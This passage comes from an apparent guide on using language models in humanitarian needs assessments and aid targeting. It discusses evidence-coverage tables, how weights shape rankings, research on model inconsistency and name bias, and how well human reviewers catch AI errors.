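Real answers helped far more. On recent American polls, giving Fable 5.2 the results of ten other questions from the same survey raised the worth of its estimates from 31 respondents to 45. An agency that can afford only a short survey might therefore use a model to estimate answers to some of the questions it left out. It would first have to test this on people like those it serves, because results from American polls are poor evidence of how well the model would work in a camp in Chad.

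Albrecht argues that simulated answers may be better than nothing where fighting or disease makes a survey impossible. They are quick and cheap, and they avoid untrained interpreters. Real respondents may also shape their answers to suit an agency that controls their food. Fieldwork does have these problems, but a simulation built from earlier surveys inherits them. Where nobody can carry out a survey, the simulation also has the least material to draw on, and nobody can check its answers.

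*The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports a more basic objection from aid workers and mediators at a workshop on the avatars, who said that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Albrecht agrees that avatars should complement real people and wants refugee-led organisations to have the power to approve or change them. A reasonable use is to try out a questionnaire before fieldwork, when a bad answer wastes only a few minutes. Albrecht's suggestion of using Amina's answers to make a quick case to donors about which population to prioritise is much harder to defend, because an invented refugee's answers would then compete with real refugees' claims for funding.

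### Building a table of what is known

An evidence-coverage table makes gaps visible before anyone writes a summary. OCHA's data team already does something similar for whole countries, marking each topic as up to date, out of date or unavailable. An assessment needs the same information for smaller areas and for particular groups:

1. **List the areas and groups before opening the reports.** Staff can use the official list of districts, the last census and the knowledge of people who live there. They should not ask a model to build the list from the reports, because it would leave out anyone the reports leave out.
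2. **Enter the evidence.** Each group in each area gets a row, and each type of need gets a column, including needs that the coding list lacks. Every cell gives the best source, its date and the people it covers.
3. **Label every cell.** "Measured" means that someone recently collected data from this group in this area. "Inferred" means that the figure comes from another place, group or time, or from an indirect sign such as a satellite image. Everything else is "unknown".
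4. **Ask local people to challenge it.** Local staff and community groups look for missing rows and labels that claim too much.

For two of the invented districts, part of the table might look like this before the later survey:

| Area and group | Food | Water | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lomar, people in camps | Measured: 400 households, May | Measured: same survey | Measured: 60 private interviews, May |
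| Lomar, displaced people outside camps | Inferred: from camp survey | Unknown | Unknown |
| Imbra, town | Measured: 50 households, April | Measured: same survey | Unknown |
| Imbra, villages | Unknown | Inferred: satellite images of dry ponds | Unknown |

A reviewer who has this table would reject the ranking that put Imbra last. The summary could instead read: "We cannot compare hunger in Imbra with the other districts. Four fifths of its people live in villages where nobody has collected data on food." Staff can then phone traders and health workers in the villages, or interview people who have recently left. Those who left may have been richer or healthier than those who stayed, so a cell based on their answers should be marked "inferred" rather than "measured". If the only source is a simulated interview, the cell should stay "unknown".

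If men answered a household survey on behalf of their wives, the women's needs should be labelled "inferred", even if the sample was large. If an agency holds data that are too sensitive to share, the cell should read "measured, restricted", so that nobody assumes the needs were never measured.

The people who challenge the table can also be unrepresentative. Albrecht points out that those who agree or get permission to join a focus group may not be those who most need aid. An agency should therefore directly approach organisations of people with disabilities, women's groups and displaced people outside the camps, rather than rely on one community leader to choose who attends.

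A model can do some of the searching. Haas notes that AI sometimes reveals gaps that aid workers have overlooked, and it is more likely to do so when it has to find a source for each cell in a fixed table. A person then opens the source and decides on the label. A table covering 12 districts, six groups and five types of need has 360 cells. Checking them at four minutes each takes 24 person-hours, and a half-day meeting with eight local people adds another 32. In a sudden emergency, a team could start with food and safety alone and finish the first version in a day or two.

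The table can put people at risk, since an armed group could use it to find where an unregistered minority lives. Staff should ask trusted members of that minority whether they want a row for their community. If they don't, the agency can use a broader label, such as "people who avoid registration", and keep any details in a restricted file.

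## Reviewing rankings of places, projects and households

Ranking who should receive aid first requires both facts, such as how many people in each district lack food, and value judgements, such as whether to help the worst off or the largest number. A reviewer can check the facts against their sources, but even complete evidence does not settle the value judgements. People have to make those judgements openly before a model produces the ranking, because the result can look purely factual.

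### How the weights decide the order

Suppose an agency has $300,000 and has to choose which of three invented districts to fund first.

| District | People in need | Severity | Cost of helping one person | People $300,000 would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varn | 4,000 | 5 | $150 | 2,000 |
| Sollo | 12,000 | 4 | $50 | 6,000 |
| Meric | 30,000 | 3 | $30 | 10,000 |

To combine severity with reach (the number of people the money would help), the agency converts both to a scale from 0 to 100, with the lowest district at 0 and the highest at 100. Varn scores 100 for severity and 0 for reach, Sollo scores 50 for each, and Meric scores 0 for severity and 100 for reach. The agency then decides how much weight to give severity and reach.

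| Weights | Varn | Sollo | Meric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% severity, 30% reach | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 30% severity, 70% reach | 30 | 50 | 70 |

Both weightings are defensible, and more data would not settle the choice between them. Someone who prefers the first can cite the principle of impartiality, which McElhinney and colleagues describe as giving priority to the most urgent cases. The argument for the second is that the same money would help 8,000 more people in Meric than in Varn.

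The scale can matter as much as the weights. With 40% on severity and 60% on reach, Meric comes first with 60 points, ahead of Sollo with 50 and Varn with 40. Suppose an agency then adds a fourth district at severity 3, where helping one person costs $15 and the money would reach 20,000 people. This district sets a new top for the reach scale, so Meric's reach score drops from 100 to 44 and Sollo's from 50 to 22. Varn still has 40 points, but Sollo now has 33 and Meric 27. The order of the original three districts has reversed, although nothing about them has changed. The agency can prevent this by fixing the top and bottom of each scale in advance.

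Rankings of project proposals involve the same choice. Suppose one NGO asks for $90,000 to help 3,000 people beside a main road, and another asks for the same amount to help 600 people in villages that a flood has cut off. If a model is told to rank the proposals by "value for money", it will probably put the roadside project first. The villagers would then get lower priority because they are hard to reach, without anyone having decided that they should.

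A model still favours some people over others when it isn't told how to weight the criteria. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) showed eight models ten pairs of homeless households and had them choose which household in each pair should get a scarce place in longer-term housing. In one version, the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven tended to choose the one at lower risk. An agency that switched from GPT-3.5 to one of the others would have reversed its policy on who comes first without discussing the change.

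People should therefore set and publish the weights and scales before the model runs. If they choose them after seeing the results, they can pick weights that favour the district they already prefer. A language model can help find the severity levels and costs, but a spreadsheet should calculate the scores. Publishing the weights does let applicants adapt to them, as they could have with the word counts in OCHA's proposal-review prototype, so the weights should apply to facts that reviewers can verify.

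It is harder to say who should choose the weights. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model that would learn them from how people in many cultures respond to 27 dilemmas about scarce aid. So far it has learned only from artificial answers that followed a pattern Nowak set in advance. It recovered that pattern, which is a useful test of the method but isn't evidence of what real people want. Nowak is keeping the names of the seven criteria secret until August 2030 so that they do not influence participants. That is reasonable for a study, but until then an agency could not explain a ranking that used them.

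Averaging people's views can also produce a rule nobody supports. If half the people consulted want severity to have 90% of the weight and the other half want it to have 10%, the average of 50% gives all three districts the same score. Nowak's model avoids this by representing several patterns of judgement separately, but someone still has to choose among them.

### How consistently models rank people

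An agency can check whether a model produces the same ranking twice before asking whether the ranking is fair. Pokharel and colleagues tested this on real questionnaires from 1,584 households seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. They ran two small open-weight models on their own computers to protect privacy. Each model compared pairs of households, and software combined the answers into a ranking.

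The correlation between a model's rankings from two runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. If the scores follow a bell curve, then at a correlation of 0.25, an agency helping the top fifth of households would choose only about three in ten of the same households in the second run, compared with two in ten if it chose at random. Each run covered a random 40% of the possible pairs, so some of the instability may come from comparing different pairs.

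The rankings also correlated only weakly with the official vulnerability scores (−0.20 to 0.22). Those scores have faults too, so the mismatch does not prove the models wrong. More worryingly, unanswered questions affected some of the rankings. A woman should not move up or down a list because she declines to say whether a partner abused her.

Larger models, including GPT-4, were more consistent on the ten pairs of households, mostly giving the same answer whenever a pair was repeated. But without risk predictions, they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others.

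A model can also contradict itself within a single run. It might put family A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so that no ranking fits all three answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with an old statistic, the coefficient of consistency:

consistency = 1 − (circular triples ÷ the largest possible number of circular triples)

For example, a model that compares every pair among five families makes ten comparisons. Suppose one family wins four of them, two families win two each, and two win one each. Five families form ten triples. A triple is not circular if one family beats the other two. The family with four wins does this in six triples, and each family with two wins does it in one, which leaves 10 − 8 = 2 circular triples. Five families can have at most 5 circular triples, so the consistency is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

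This test and the repeat run can give different results. Among three small models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients, Llama contradicted itself least on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs. More comparisons made the rankings more stable but did not make contradictions rarer. More comparisons should therefore help when a model rarely contradicts itself but its rankings vary between runs, while frequent contradictions give the agency reason to distrust the model's judgements. Neither test would detect a steady bias.

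Comparing pairs is practical for places but not for long household lists. Thirty districts make 435 pairs, whereas 10,000 households make almost 50 million.

### How names and wording change the result

Much of the evidence on bias in rankings comes from giving models requests that differ only in the applicant's name. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The names suggested that the applicants were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of them, and divided $10,000 among the applicants in each group.

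Models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side. An agency that tests a model on individual appeals can't assume the result holds when the model ranks them.

The test's design also affected the result. When the appeals in a group differed only in the names, models mostly split the money equally, and the average gap by race was $36. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap was $121, or about 5% of the average share if four people divide the $10,000. A test that changes only the names could therefore miss most of the bias that appears in ordinary use.

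The stated cause of hardship affected the models' decisions far more than the applicant's name did, by roughly ten times in many comparisons. Models gave more to people whose troubles were outside their control, such as an applicant who needed rent after being laid off, than to those who needed it after losing a job through drinking. The public in Western countries tends to do the same. Aid agencies are supposed to respond to need alone, so a family facing eviction because of a father's drinking should not rank lower for that reason. Lukk's appeals were in English and resembled American crowdfunding pages. An agency in Somalia would have to test clan names and local reasons for blame instead.

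Newer models do not necessarily match people's judgments of fairness more closely. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their own share of some divided goods was acceptable, and compared the answers with those of 150 people. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main test, matched people 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, matched them 67% of the time. The models also applied different standards to accepting a share and to swapping it with someone else's. This is only indirect evidence about aid, because the models judged their own share and the study left out fairness based on need.

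None of these experiments used files from an aid programme, and the tests on real households used small models that are now well behind the best. A current model may be much more consistent, which an agency can check by running its own list through it twice.

### What older scoring systems teach

Scoring systems older than today's language models show what happens when organisations act on a ranking.

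Togo's Novissi programme used machine learning on mobile phone records to choose the poorest 29% of people for cash transfers. Nowak summarises the evaluation that Aiken and colleagues published in 2022:

| Method | Share of eligible people left out |
|---|---|
| Phone data, rural programme as deployed | 53% |
| Choosing by area, the government's options | 55–67% |
| Proxy means test, fully calibrated | About 37% |

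Although the phone data left out more than half of the people who qualified, choosing by area would have done worse, and choosing 29% of people at random would have left out 71% of those who qualified. The proxy means test would have done better, but it required a national register of households, which Togo did not have. Nowak also cites a review of 42 anti-poverty schemes in 25 countries, all of which left out at least 44% of the people they were meant to reach. An agency should therefore compare a model with the methods it could use instead, and expect large errors from all of them.

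Los Angeles's housing agency used to rank homeless people with the VI-SPDAT, a points-based questionnaire that was also one of the official scores in the St. Louis research. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), white people tended to score higher than others, and the score did not accurately capture how vulnerable someone was. After finding that the score was biased, the agency stopped using it to rank people and now uses it to decide who is eligible. That makes sense for any score that can separate clear cases but can't distinguish the 1,990th family from the 2,010th. Choosing by lottery among families close to the cut-off would be more honest than ranking them precisely.

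WFP ranks places with HungerMap Live, which combines data on food, weather, conflict and prices to forecast where hunger will worsen. According to a UN account carried by allAfrica in August 2026, WFP used the platform in Somalia to identify Burhakaba district as being in urgent need, then gave food assistance to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. The platform also helps staff decide which communities to help first and whether to send cash or treatment for malnutrition, although it can't replace assessments on the ground.

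The account is about a district the platform flagged. To judge the ranking, you would also need to know which districts the platform rated less urgent and how many people went hungry there. WFP reaches only one in ten Somalis in need, so a district the platform wrongly ranks low may get nothing. Simon Renk, who leads this analysis for WFP in Somalia, says the platform gives stronger evidence for setting priorities, but "it doesn't make the shortage of support acceptable".

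### The families that a review of the list cannot find

When a model produces a list of households for food aid, staff naturally check the names on it. In an invented example, 10,000 households apply for 2,000 places, and 2,000 of them qualify. The model chooses 1,400 of the households that qualify.

| | Qualify | Do not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Not selected | 600 | 7,400 | 8,000 |
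| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

A supplier could truthfully call this model 88% accurate, since it sorted 8,800 of the 10,000 households correctly, but it left out 30% of the families who qualify. A model that selected nobody would be 80% accurate.

The 600 households that were wrongly left out make up 7.5% of the 8,000 not selected. Staff cannot find them by reviewing the 2,000 selected households. A perfect review of that list would remove 600 households that do not qualify and free 600 places. But if staff then gave those places to the next 600 households in the ranking, and 30% of those qualified, only 180 of the places would go to households that qualify.

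Staff therefore need to look at the households that the model did not select. They can start by visiting a random sample of 200, which would include about 15 that qualify. From that result, they could estimate that about 4% to 12% of the 8,000 households, or 320 to 960, qualify.

To find more of these families, staff can review the households just below the cut-off. If 300 of the next 1,000 qualify, this review would find half of the 600. The other 300 would be further down, perhaps because the model ranked a whole group too low, such as widows who live with relatives. If several of the missed families in the random sample are of one kind, staff should search the rest of the list for others like them.

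Visiting the sample takes 200 hours at an hour per visit, and reviewing 1,000 files at 15 minutes each takes another 250. The visitors should not know the model's decisions. Including some selected households in the visits helps to hide those decisions and also shows how many of these households do not qualify.

The agency also needs open places for the wrongly excluded families it finds. If it fills all 2,000 places on the first day, it can help one of these families only by taking food from another. Holding back 200 places until the checks and appeals are over would avoid some of these swaps, but it would delay aid to 200 families.

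### Changing details that should not matter

In a second check, staff test whether irrelevant details affect a family's position. They run 100 files twice without changes to measure how far families move by chance. They then change one detail in each file, such as a name that suggests a nationality or clan, and run the files again. If families move 400 places on average when nothing has changed, one family moving 300 places after a name change means little. But if 80 of the 100 families drop after the name changes, the model is probably using the name.

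Lukk found that obvious comparisons conceal bias, so the original file and its altered copy should never appear in the same batch. Each batch should look like ordinary work, with families in different situations. Staff can use the same method to test whether the order of the files affects the model's answers, as earlier studies found it can. They can also test whether an interviewer's phrasing matters, since one interviewer may write "she has not found work" and another "she does not work" about the same woman.

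Reviewers can test a ranking of project proposals by changing the applicant's name, the length and the quality of the English. If a proposal ranks higher when a well-known UN agency's name replaces a local NGO's, reviewers should hide the names from the model. If it ranks higher after an editor improves the English without changing the plan, the ranking favors agencies that can afford editors.

### Comparing the model with a simple rule

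An agency can also test whether it needs the model by comparing the model's ranking with one from a short points system that anyone can follow. The system might give points for a disability, for having no adult earner and for recent displacement.

Suppose that 1,500 families appear on both lists, 500 only on the model's and 500 only on the rule's. Staff need to visit only families that appear on one list. They visit 50 from each group and find that 25 of the model's families and 15 of the rule's are eligible. At those rates, about 250 of the 500 families only on the model's list are eligible, compared with about 150 of the 500 only on the rule's. Using the model's list would therefore reach about 100 more eligible families, although 100 visits are barely enough to show that the difference is real.

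The agency still has to decide whether that gain justifies a ranking that is harder to explain. With the points system, staff can show a mother exactly how they reached her score, and she can correct a mistake on the spot. A language model's explanation may not show how the model reached its result. If the model does no better than the points system, the agency should use the points system. But a simple rule can also be unfair, as Los Angeles found, so it needs the same checks on excluded families.

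### Notice, reasons and appeal

Some errors are easiest for the affected family to spot. To challenge an error, the family needs to know that a ranking exists, what information it contains about them and who can change it. McElhinney and colleagues describe a right to know when automation is in use, to understand how it affects a decision, and to contest the result.

Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp is an example of why reviewing rankings matters even without AI. Until August 2025, everyone there received the same amount of food aid. UNHCR and WFP then began to target aid by vulnerability in response to budget cuts, as Yahya explains in *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025). Yahya is a refugee and researcher who has lived in the camp for more than a decade.

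The new system had four categories, according to allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, by researchers who have worked in Kakuma for nine years. People in the first category received $8 a month and those in the second $4. The other two categories, about a third of the camp's 300,000 refugees, received nothing. Protests followed, and police killed at least two people. WFP later gave the third category $4 a month.

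The first category was meant to include single mothers. Louise, a single mother with young children, no job and no support, was in the third. The system may have had a reason for this, such as a record of income, or it may have had her details wrong. The researchers found that a lack of transparency left many people unsure how the system had classified them. A useful notice would say something like this:

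> Your household is in category 3 because our records show that an adult earns money from a shop. If this is wrong, tell the help desk by 30 June. You will keep receiving food until a staff member has checked.

Louise could answer that notice in one sentence, but a notice that gave only "vulnerability score: 41" would leave her with nothing to correct. If a model helped produce the result, the notice should state this. It should also be available as a recorded message in local languages for people who can't read.

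The person who hears the appeal needs the authority to change the result and the time to look at new evidence. Two stories in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (Kapila, 2026) illustrate this, though Kapila gives no source for either. Both are about refugees who lost their food aid. A chatbot passed Razia's case to a human decision-maker, who restored her aid within a day. Azmat, an elderly man who couldn't update his fingerprints or other biometric data, had no way to reach a human decision-maker.

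Software can still help people make a complaint. Pierluigi, de France and Weiss report in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* that many users of an aid agency's chatbot in Lebanon preferred it to staff for certain topics. The chatbot used messages written by staff, not generative AI. Pierluigi and colleagues say people must still be able to reach an aid worker when a request concerns a right or their protection.

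Appeals take staff time. If the 100,000 people whom WFP cut off in Kakuma lived in households of five, and one household in ten appealed, staff would have 2,000 cases. At 45 minutes each, these would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of work for one person. An agency that can't spare this time can't run such a ranking safely. Appeals also miss people who are ill, afraid or unaware of the process, so the agency still has to check a sample of the households it left out.

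When an agency ranks districts, families don't receive individual decisions they can contest, but McElhinney and colleagues say communities also have the right to challenge decisions. Before the agency allocates money, it could send each district's figures to local officials, community groups and NGOs and give them a week to correct mistakes. In the example with Varn, Sollo and Meric, people in Varn might show that a reopened road has halved the cost of reaching them.

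### What consultation would have to change

In December 2024, eight months before the new food categories took effect in Kakuma, CDAC Network and FilmAid consulted people in the camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement about AI. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls this the first documented effort to involve refugees in designing and governing AI. The consultation exposed imbalances of power that undermined people's involvement, and gaps between the theory of participation and what agencies do.

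The food categories illustrate that imbalance, though the article on them does not mention AI. None of the refugees the researchers interviewed supported the new system, whichever category they were in. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," said Amina, a single mother of two. That is a value judgement about how to share food, and refugees would not be able to express it in a consultation limited to the weights in a ranking.

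Suppose the first two categories had 100,000 people each. Giving $8 a month to each person in the first and $4 to each person in the second would cost $1.2 million, enough to give all 300,000 people $4. The researchers argue that equal shares waste little in Kakuma because nearly everyone is poor and better-off families share with their neighbours, whereas a family put in the wrong category may get nothing. But a child-headed household would get half as much under equal shares, and may have no relatives to share with. People in the camp know more than the agency about how much neighbours share.

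Vinck and Pham say that genuine consultation allows people to disagree and to challenge the categories themselves. An agency that wants this kind of consultation on rankings should hold it before anyone chooses a model, include equal shares as an option, and publish what changed as a result. CDAC Network's *Community-in-the-loop* argues that communities need their own role in designing and supervising the system, because the "human in the loop" could be a technical adviser at headquarters.

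### Whether models should rank people at all

Two articles from 2026 take different views of AI in aid. Kapila, a former head of the UN in Sudan, argues that choosing whom to save is a moral act that nobody can write into an algorithm. People disagree about what "life-saving" means, and a model will favour whatever is easy to measure and may treat past neglect as a sign of low priority. People who make the choice themselves at least feel how serious it is, but leaving it to a machine can make rationing painless and leave nobody responsible. Kapila supports using AI for office work if it gives staff more time with the people they serve.

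Annan (2026), in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, argues that agencies should be among AI's strongest advocates. Annan leads research and innovation at IRC, so is partly defending IRC's own programmes. Aid has fallen by a quarter since 2024, and refusing a tool that could reach more people also leads to deaths. Annan supports using AI only if it is thoroughly tested. In the early Signpost pilots, staff in four countries spent six months judging whether the assistant's answers were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, which was still too low to drop human review, and the most sensitive questions never reached the model.

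Kapila's argument is weakest where it treats values as impossible to encode. People can choose weights for a spreadsheet to apply, and Kapila acknowledges that aid workers already turn suffering into severity scores. Feeling the burden of a choice also doesn't make someone fair, and Nowak cites research showing that people tend to favour their own group. But the concern about responsibility is well founded, because a committee can approve a model's ranking without anyone having chosen who goes without aid.

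Annan's case is stronger for finding people than for ranking them. IRC plans to test AI and satellite images in Somalia to find children whom the census missed, so that it can vaccinate them, and hopes to find 10% to 20% more children. If the tool works, it adds people to a list, and a mistake mostly means a wasted trip, whereas a mistake in a household ranking can leave a family without food. By Annan's standard, a model should pass a demanding test before an agency relies on it to rank households, and none of the models in the experiments above has passed one.

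Nowak proposes a compromise in which software may put cases in a queue for people to review but may never reject anyone. This works if staff can review the whole queue. Suppose the queue has 10,000 families, the agency has 2,000 places, and staff stop at number 3,000 because the places are full. The software has in effect rejected the other 7,000 families without anyone reviewing their cases.

The rule is safer if the queue determines only who gets a visit first, and staff keep places for families further down. A language model could then collect facts from case notes and flag missing information and families who may need an urgent visit. A published formula would set the order, and a person would decide disputed cases. On present evidence, an agency should not let a language model decide by itself which families come first.

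## Making human review work in practice

Every check described so far relies on someone noticing that a model is wrong. In experiments, doctors and other professionals often fail to notice, even when they could have answered correctly on their own. An agency therefore has to choose reviewers who can recognise the likely errors, give them enough time, and measure how many errors they catch.

### How often professionals miss errors

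The experiment most like checking a drafted assessment involved 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area. Biro and colleagues gave them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, so an agency can't tell whether its review works by asking the reviewers.

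People also give up correct judgements when a machine disagrees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%.

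Better models may make the remaining errors harder to catch. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical safety, warns that people are more likely to accept a model's errors when its answers are usually right. An analyst who has checked 30 drafts without finding a mistake will probably read the next one less closely.

### When a reviewer improves the result

Review seems to work best when the reviewer can compare the output with something reliable. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find because the reviewer had to notice that something was missing. Villages left out of a needs assessment are probably hard to spot for the same reason.

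Adding a human reviewer does not always make a model's output more accurate. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier studies and found that doctors working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Agencies should therefore use human reviewers where those reviewers know more than the model. An aid worker who has just returned from a district is a better reviewer than a manager at headquarters who reads only the draft, because the aid worker knows things that no document contains.

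Reviewers are also poor at catching discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who approves household files one at a time could easily miss a pattern across thousands of them, so the agency has to test the ranking itself for bias.

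Caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people claim public benefits are the professionals who most resemble aid workers. Nava, which built a chatbot for them, reports a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* says the chatbot raised their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. But research with caseworkers in the city found that wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions, the ones caseworkers answered best without help. Reviewers should therefore check claims even when they look simple.

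### Which remedies help

Agencies often ask reviewers to form their own view before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American doctors who diagnosed written cases. Doctors who gave their own answers first scored 82%, and those who saw the model's answers first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's answers first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who answered first.

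The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order better protects people from a bad answer. It did show that the model's answers can shift towards the reviewer's. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, and 3% of the time when it was not. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore withhold their own from the model. Writing down a view before seeing the model's answer is still worthwhile, because it takes little time and later shows whether the model changed the analyst's mind.

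Showing sources helped overall but carried a risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, then saw a model's answers with citations and revised their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong and a citation seemed to support its answer, doctors who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. These groups are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Even so, the result is a good reason for someone checking figures not to stop once they find the matching number in the cited document.

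The evidence that a model's explanations help reviewers is weaker. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that harm. In another, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. Reviewers should spend their time checking the source rather than the model's explanation.

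Training alone does not keep reviewers from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases after 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. Because all the doctors had the training, the trial can't show how much it helped.

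*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared American military cadets with members of the public of similar age and education. The results suggest, but do not prove, that the cadets' training helped them use AI advice appropriately. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more, or thought they knew such tools well, did worse when it was wrong, so the most enthusiastic user in an office may not be the best reviewer.

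### How far the results apply to aid work

None of these experiments tested aid workers checking a needs assessment. In the three with reported AI error rates, between 22% and 50% of the output was wrong, which is probably more than a good current model would get wrong on an easy task. Several also used older models, such as GPT-4o. Doctors in the experiments worked on cases with known answers, while an analyst may never learn how many people in a district needed food. But an analyst can often settle a claim by opening its source, which a doctor can't do with a difficult diagnosis.

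The hiring and lending experiment is probably the best guide to household selection, because its participants also chose among applicants. Legal sources are more useful for establishing duties than for judging how well reviewers perform. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the EU requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias as a vague recognition of human fallibility. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness of this bias will not be enough.

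Aid workers probably also accept too many wrong outputs, but nobody can predict the rate from a trial with radiologists. An agency has to measure the rate with its own reviewers and documents.

### Who reviews what

People with different knowledge catch different errors. Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* (2026) recommends matching the reviewer to the decision, and gives the example of a water officer, a protection specialist and a data analyst. For a drafted needs assessment, an agency could divide the work like this:

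| Role | Must see | Should record |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The instructions to the model, the documents it received and the draft | Main findings, written before reading the draft; changes made afterwards |
| Figure checker | The original documents, not only the cited passages | Which figures they traced, what they found and what they corrected |
| Protection specialist | The original answers about violence, abuse or discrimination | Cases referred and dangerous details removed |
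| Local reviewer | The draft in a language they read well, and the evidence-coverage table | Missing places and groups; claims that conflict with what they know |
| Person who can stop the system | Error rates, rejected outputs, complaints and incidents | Each decision to continue, change, pause or end the use, with reasons |

One person can hold two roles, but the analyst who produced the draft should not be the only person who checks it. The local reviewer should be paid for the work and free to disagree with the agency.

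McElhinney and colleagues tell agencies to decide, before the system goes live, who has the authority to pause, change or shut it down. That person should not need permission from a donor or supplier, and needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Agencies would also be wise to choose someone whose targets do not depend on the model's success. An agency can realistically stop using the model only if staff can do the work without it, so the agency should keep its manual templates and have staff practise using them for a day.

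### What counts as a review

Human review works only if the reviewer has the sources, enough time to compare them with the draft, and the power to change it. Consider a hypothetical draft with 60 claims, each linked to the relevant page of its source. If each claim takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes three hours. A manager who approves the draft in ten minutes has ten seconds per claim, which is too little time to compare it with its source.

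An agency that produces five such drafts a week needs 15 hours to check them, plus time to trace the most important figures to their origin. If it has only five hours, it can ask the model for 20 claims per draft instead of 60, or check a sample and label the rest as unchecked. Time savings are not guaranteed even in medicine, where Wang and colleagues found no overall difference in time across three studies.

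TechDispatch (2025), a data protection publication, lists common false assumptions about human overseers, including that they know what to do and can do it. Managers can check both assumptions by watching a review and asking which documents the reviewer opened. McElhinney and colleagues recommend looking at how often staff override the system and asking them whether they feel able to.

How often reviewers override the model is hard to interpret alone. Reviewers who never change anything may have an excellent model or may have stopped reading, while those who change half the drafts may be careful or may be replacing correct text with their own mistakes. Testing reviewers on drafts whose errors are already known can distinguish these cases.

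### Testing the reviewers

Planted errors can test both human reviewers and a checking model. To test a reviewer, a colleague puts 20 errors in a copy of a fully checked draft and assigns it as ordinary work. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. The colleague then counts how many planted errors the reviewer found and how many correct claims the reviewer wrongly changed. Afterwards, the colleague deletes the test copy so that nobody can mistake it for a real assessment.

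Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 errors planted as a test. If real errors are equally hard to find, about 3 in every 10 will remain after review. One test of this size gives only a rough estimate, because the true share missed could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Several tests give a better one.

If one reviewer catches 70% of errors, a second reviewer with the same catch rate would find 70% of the rest, as long as the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. Together they would miss 9% of the errors, or about 2 in every 20. But reviewers with similar backgrounds often miss similar things.

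Suppose 14 of the planted errors are wrong places or dates and six are wrong definitions, such as "affected" in place of "in need". The first reviewer finds 13 of the wrong places and dates but only one of the wrong definitions. The table compares three possible second reviewers, each of whom also finds 14 errors alone. Suppose also that, within each kind of error, the two reviewers miss errors independently.

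| Second reviewer | Errors left out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Has the same weakness with definitions | About 4 |
| Finds 70% of each kind | About 2 |
| Finds 5 of the 6 wrong definitions and 9 of the other 14 errors | About 1 |

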